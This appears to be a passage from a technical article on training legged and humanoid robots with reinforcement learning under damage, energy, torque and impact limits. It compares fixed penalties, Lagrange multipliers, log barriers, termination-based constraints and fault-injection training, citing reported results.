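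Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, had the same trouble with energy use on BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall. They tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The low weights didn't reduce energy use enough, and the high ones made the robot unstable, so it often fell.

Several penalties are harder to tune together because the right weight for each depends on the others. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) log one tuning session for a simulated walking robot that knocked its body against things, slid its feet and used the wrong gait. To stop the body contact, they raised its weight from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000. The last increase also stopped the sliding, but it cut the reward for speed from 0.96 to 0.78, so they went back to 1,000. The weight that finally corrected the gait made the feet slide more again. The session took nine rounds, compared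 with three when they set the same requirements as limits. This is an illustration by people who favour limits, not a controlled comparison, but the difficulty is familiar to people who have tuned such rewards.

Fixed penalty weights remain common. *Push the Limit* (2026), which trains a full-size humanoid to sprint, penalises torques above 90% of the motor's limit with a weight of 0.01 and joint speeds above 90% of their limit with a weight of 5. The larger weight on speed does not necessarily make it the heavier penalty, since torque and speed have different units.

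### Letting the training program find the weight

A *constrained decision problem* keeps the task and the harm apart. Let J(π) be the average total reward of a policy π, and C(π) its average total cost, for example in units of damage. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. A classic way to solve the problem is to subtract λ C(π) from the reward, as before, but to let the training program adjust λ after each round:

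λ ← max(0, λ + β (C(π) − d))

The weight λ is now a *Lagrange multiplier*, and β sets how fast it changes. λ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the limit.

In the example with two gaits, suppose the limit is 2 units of damage per outing and β = 0.1. The rough gait exceeds the limit by 2 units, so λ rises by 0.2 per outing, from 0 to 0.8. At 0.8 the gentle gait has the higher reward after the damage penalty, and the robot switches to it. Its damage is now 1 unit under the limit, so λ falls to 0.7 and then to 0.6, where the rough gait has the higher penalized reward again. From then on the robot uses the rough gait on one outing in three. Its damage averages exactly 2 units, and its reward before the penalty averages 8.67 points, compared with 8 for always walking gently.

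The robot has met the limit, but whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of damage. Material fatigue adds up, so it is reasonable to limit the average. If one rough outing can snap a gear, the policy has to stay within the limit at every step rather than only on average.

The multiplier can also swing much more widely than in this example, because a neural network takes many updates to change its behaviour. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit. By then it is too high, so the policy becomes overcautious and the multiplier falls too far. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, damped these swings by making the multiplier respond to the current excess and the cost's rate of change, as well as the accumulated excess. They give wear on a robot's components as an example of harm to limit during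 learning. In a simulator, the swings damage no hardware, and only the final policy has to respect the limit.

Huang and colleagues limited BRUCE to 60 joules per 24-second episode, or 2.5 watts, and used a multiplier that started at zero. In ten runs on the real robot at about 0.12 metres per second, the motors used 1.75 watts on average, compared with 3.91 watts for a policy trained with a fixed energy penalty. The team still had to search for a good limit, trying five values from 20 to 100 joules, but a limit in joules is easier to reason about than a weight of 0.03.

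Two details make this result less useful for preventing damage. The cost is mechanical power, which leaves out the heat from holding a joint still. Also, when the team added limits on foot clearance, foot speed at contact and collisions between the robot's own parts, episodes became much shorter and the policy never met the collision limit. Huang and colleagues suspect that a humanoid, with its small feet, has far fewer acceptable ways to move than a four-legged robot.

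### Eleven limits on a walking robot

Kim and colleagues handled eleven limits at once, mostly on four-legged robots, with a logarithmic barrier instead of a multiplier. Their program maximises

J(π) + (1/t) × Σ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π))

where k numbers the limits and t is a constant. The logarithm plunges as a cost approaches its limit, so the policy feels the limit before it breaks it. An untrained policy breaks many limits from the start, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. The program therefore loosens each limit to just above the policy's current cost and tightens it as the policy improves.

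The limits covered joint torque, joint speed, posture, gait and contact by any part other than the feet. The team used the same method to train seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kilograms, adapting some limits to each robot's size but retuning only one reward weight. For comparison, they tuned a conventional twelve-term reward for their own robot, Raibo, where it worked about as well. When they applied that reward unchanged to ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy, the robot walked poorly. The right size for a penalty weight depends on everything else in the reward, whereas a torque limit in newton-metres has the same meaning on any robot.

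In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the real Raibo had a torque cost of 0.002 and a speed cost of 0.001, both under the limit of 0.025. Each cost is the average share of joints outside their permitted range. With twelve joints, a limit of 0.025 would let one joint exceed its maximum torque 30% of the time if the others never did. The measured torque cost of 0.002 means that no joint exceeded its maximum more than 2.4% of the time, which is reassuring, but the limit did not guarantee a rate that low.

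The permitted ranges can come from the robot's description file, which saves work but carries over any errors in the file. A policy can also satisfy all eleven limits and still overheat a knee.

### Ending the reward when the policy breaks a limit

A simulator can enforce some limits, such as a cap on torque, without the policy having to learn them. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) reports no violations on two simulated humanoids whose commands pass through a layer that adjusts them to fit the limits. But as *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) points out, a simulator cannot cap the force from the ground in the same way. That force depends on how the robot lands, so the policy has to learn to land differently.

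Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, turned such limits into a risk of losing all later reward. At each step their program calculates

δ = largest of pᵢ × min(vᵢ / mᵢ, 1)

where vᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, mᵢ is a running average of the worst recent violations of that limit, and pᵢ is the highest probability that the engineer allows. It then multiplies the reward from that moment on by 1 − δ, while the simulated robot carries on moving. With pᵢ = 0.25, a violation half as bad as the recent worst costs the policy 12.5% of everything it could still earn. If the violation lasts for a second, at 50 decisions per second, only about a thousandth of the later reward remains.

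This penalty scales with the reward the robot could lose, so the engineer does not have to balance the two. It also reduces the incentive to do nothing. If rewards are never negative, a robot that breaks limits as it walks still scores at least zero, so it can't do worse than one that stands still for zero points. If rewards were negative, breaking limits would raise the robot's score by removing some of them, and the policy would learn to do it.

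The probability has to be low at first. When Chane-Sane and colleagues set every pᵢ to 1, the policy learned nothing, because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. Every attempt scored zero, so the policy couldn't tell better attempts from worse ones. They kept the value at 1 only for foot forces and for collisions of the body or knees. For all other limits, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

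They tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with limits of 3 newton-metres of torque and 16 radians per second at each joint and 50 newtons at each foot. In simulation on flat ground, a joint exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for their version of an earlier constrained method. On the real robot, policies from four training runs made 160 attempts at stairs, a slope and a 24-centimetre platform. The policies succeeded in 79% of these attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the method limits torque, but the paper doesn't report how hard the real robot's feet hit the ground.

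However, the robot's caution often made it refuse to climb the stairs sideways, and it succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts. When the team also made following the speed command a constraint, success on those stairs doubled to 85%, but the share of time spent above the torque limit rose from 0.5% to 1.7% across all the obstacles.

Multiplying later rewards by 1 − δ gives the same average score as a robot that breaks for good with probability δ at each step, so it crudely restores the damage variable that the simulator lacks. For slow wear, however, setting δ to the real chance of breakage would make it far too small to matter in training. In the earlier gait example, δ would be about 1 in 25 million per decision for gait A and 1 in 5 million for the faster gait B. With a discount factor of 0.99, an engineer would have to multiply both figures by about 3,000 before training preferred gait A.

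### Harder limits and earlier warnings

Immediate termination can work if the limits start loose. In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation*, Kim, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) taught a robot the size of a child's bicycle to do a front flip, which the real robot completed. They ended a training episode as soon as the wheels landed too fast or the joints' total mechanical power, a stand-in for peak current, went too high. They chose termination because the robot can't recover from a hard landing that fractures it or from a current high enough to shut it down. They tightened most of these limits gradually as the policy improved, which probably explains why termination worked here when the all-or-nothing version failed on Solo-12. The bicycle also had far fewer limits than Solo-12, which had sixty or more.

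Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, instead changed the method to act before the robot reaches a limit. The risk of losing later reward starts at 70% of the limit and rises from there. Starting at 90% led to slightly more violations, and starting at 50% made training collapse. On a real Unitree G1, the average acceleration of the upper-body joints was less than half what it was with a well-tuned smoothness penalty (1.75 against 3.82 radians per second squared). For the legs, where the limits were much looser, it was only slightly lower (10.72 against 11.37).

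In the same study's simulations, the smoothness penalty broke the limits less often than Chane-Sane's method on three of four measures. Two of those measures concern the upper body, where the comparison is unfair because the team had given Chane-Sane's method only the looser leg limits. Each method did slightly better on one of the two leg measures. A carefully tuned penalty can evidently work as well as a limit, and the limit's advantage is mostly that it needs less tuning.

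Chane-Sane's method has spread partly because it needs few extra components. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) lists uses of it in vision-guided walking and in pushing objects. It also notes that multiplier methods usually need a separate estimate of future cost for each limit, which complicates training as the number of limits grows. Kim and colleagues reduced that burden by having one network estimate all the costs.

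### What varied training can and cannot fix

All these teams used domain randomisation alongside their limits. Huang and colleagues varied BRUCE's payload by half a kilogram either way, the floor's friction between 0.1 and 2.0, motor strength between 90% and 110%, and the delay before commands take effect between 0 and 10 milliseconds. A policy that walks well across these ranges does not depend on one exact value of any of them, so it should also walk well on the real robot if the robot's values fall within them.

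But none of these ranges penalizes stamping, because every copy of the simulator still leaves out the damage. Very wide ranges also tend to produce conservative controllers that do nothing especially well.

Randomisation helps against damage once the simulator has a damage formula to vary. Suppose a plate suffers damage above 50 newtons. A policy can learn to press with 49.9 newtons and incur no penalty, even though the true threshold is uncertain. If the simulator instead draws the threshold evenly from 40 to 60 newtons in each episode, pressing with 49.9 newtons is penalised for an average excess of about 2.5 newtons, which favours pressing more gently. *FORGE* varied its force threshold in this way, though mainly so that a user could choose the threshold later.

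### Practising with broken joints

Training on damaged robots aims instead to keep them working after something has failed. A well-known example is *Robots that can adapt like animals*, by Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015). A search in simulation builds a large map of different ways to walk. When damage slows the real robot, it tries promising entries from the map and updates its performance estimates after each trial until one works well enough. A six-legged robot recovered from five kinds of damage, including a missing leg, in less than two minutes each time. The method needs no diagnosis of the fault and uses no information about its cause.

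Newer work trains one policy to cope with faults as they happen. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) multiply a joint's torque by a factor between 0 and 1, starting at a random moment in the episode. Their robot, Kyon, weighs 68 kilograms and is too heavy to recover its balance with quick steps alone, so the policy can also change its stepping rate. They tested the policy on uneven ground in simulation and on flat ground with the real robot, where a joint lost all power while the robot was walking.

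*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed results for a Unitree Go2 that carries an arm. One network identifies the failed leg joint from recent movements, typically within about 0.05 seconds. Another adjusts the body's tilt so the robot does not lean on that leg while reaching for something. In simulation, across six joints, the robot stayed up in 92% of trials with a severely weakened joint and 81% with a dead one. With a controller that had no fault training, the figures were 38% and 29%.

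The team ran 180 trials in which the real robot had to pick an object off the ground and place it on a table. The robot stayed upright in 164 and finished the task in 139. Sixty of the trials used a locked joint, a fault that never occurred in training, and the robot stayed upright in 50 of those. The team tested no other controller on the hardware, so the trials show that the method works but not how much better it is than an alternative.

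Zhong and colleagues explain that holding a tilted posture for a long time concentrates load on particular joints and can overheat or degrade them. In their simulator, however, faults occur at random, regardless of the robot's posture. Both teams subtract a small torque penalty from the reward, which discourages effort in general. But neither makes a fault more likely when the robot strains a joint, so the policy has little reason to protect a healthy motor.

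Recovery can speed up the next failure. In one of Zhong's tests, a leg with a weak calf motor went from carrying 31% of the robot's weight to 20%, which raised the load on the other three legs from 69% to 80%. If those legs share the extra load evenly and wear follows the sixth power of load, as in the gait example, they wear out more than twice as fast. This works well for a robot that has to get home but poorly for one that keeps working for weeks. An engineer could combine the two aims by making the chance of a fault rise with the load on the joint, which neither study did.

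### Learning on the real robot

A physical robot needs no damage model because it wears out, but the learning program receives only the score. As in evolution on real robots, a gait that strains the gears can still score best, and the breakage may lower a later gait's score instead. Motor temperature is easy to add to the reward because many robots already measure it, but few have a sensor for a cracked gear tooth.

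Time is another obstacle. Ten million interactions at 50 per second take 55 hours of continuous walking, before any pauses for falls, charging and repairs. Faster methods exist, and Chane-Sane and colleagues cite one that taught a real four-legged robot to walk in 20 minutes. But 20 minutes is only about 0.25% of the life of the leg part in the gait example, so the run would reveal almost nothing about wear.

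Learning from actual breakages would take far longer. Suppose one gait breaks something every 10 hours on average and another every 20 hours. To be reasonably sure which is worse, an experimenter would need to run each for about 250 hours and repair the robot nearly 40 times in total.

The choice of training method also matters more on hardware. A multiplier that overshoots, or a policy that explores beyond a limit before learning to respect it, does no harm in a simulator but may wreck a real machine. Real robots are better suited to checking and correcting a policy than to discovering what breaks them. An engineer can learn from a few hours of measured temperatures and currents that a damage formula is wrong, then fix it and retrain in simulation.

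### Matching the remedy to the damage

For sudden damage, such as a snapped gear, limiting the peak load at every step works best, with a growing risk of losing later reward when the policy exceeds the limit. The limit should be well below the breaking load because simulated impact forces are unreliable. The program should also treat an undefined force as a violation, or a policy could go unpenalized, as Feldt's brake programs did.

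Slow damage appears long after the episode ends, so the reward should penalize each action immediately for its share of the eventual harm. The steady-state heat reward does this for motor temperature. For wear, a limit on the average works well. If the owner wants a part to last 1,000 hours, the limit is a thousandth of the part's life per hour, and training can adjust a multiplier on the wear penalty to keep the policy within it. This allows an occasional rough step, which is harmless as long as total wear stays within the limit and no single step comes near the breaking load. The main difficulty is getting the data for the fatigue formula.

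Neither method accounts well for rare accidents. If a fall down a staircase does 1,000 units of damage but happens once in 10,000 episodes, it adds only 0.1 units to the average damage per episode, and a batch of 4,096 episodes has about a two-in-three chance of containing no such fall. The engineer has to make the accident common in training by starting episodes on the edge of the stairs or pushing the robot over, as teams did when training robots to fall safely. Fault injection does the same for failures that happen despite every precaution.

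Neither a damage formula nor randomisation protects against damage that nobody has thought of. The safest course is to keep the robot close to how it has already worked without trouble. Panchal and colleagues chose their limits by measuring how an ordinary policy moved. An engineer could do the same with a controller that has run for hundreds of hours without a breakdown, and limit the new policy to the torques, speeds and impacts that controller produced. The robot would lose some speed, and it could still fail in a way those measurements don't capture, so someone would have to open the gearbox and inspect it from time to time.
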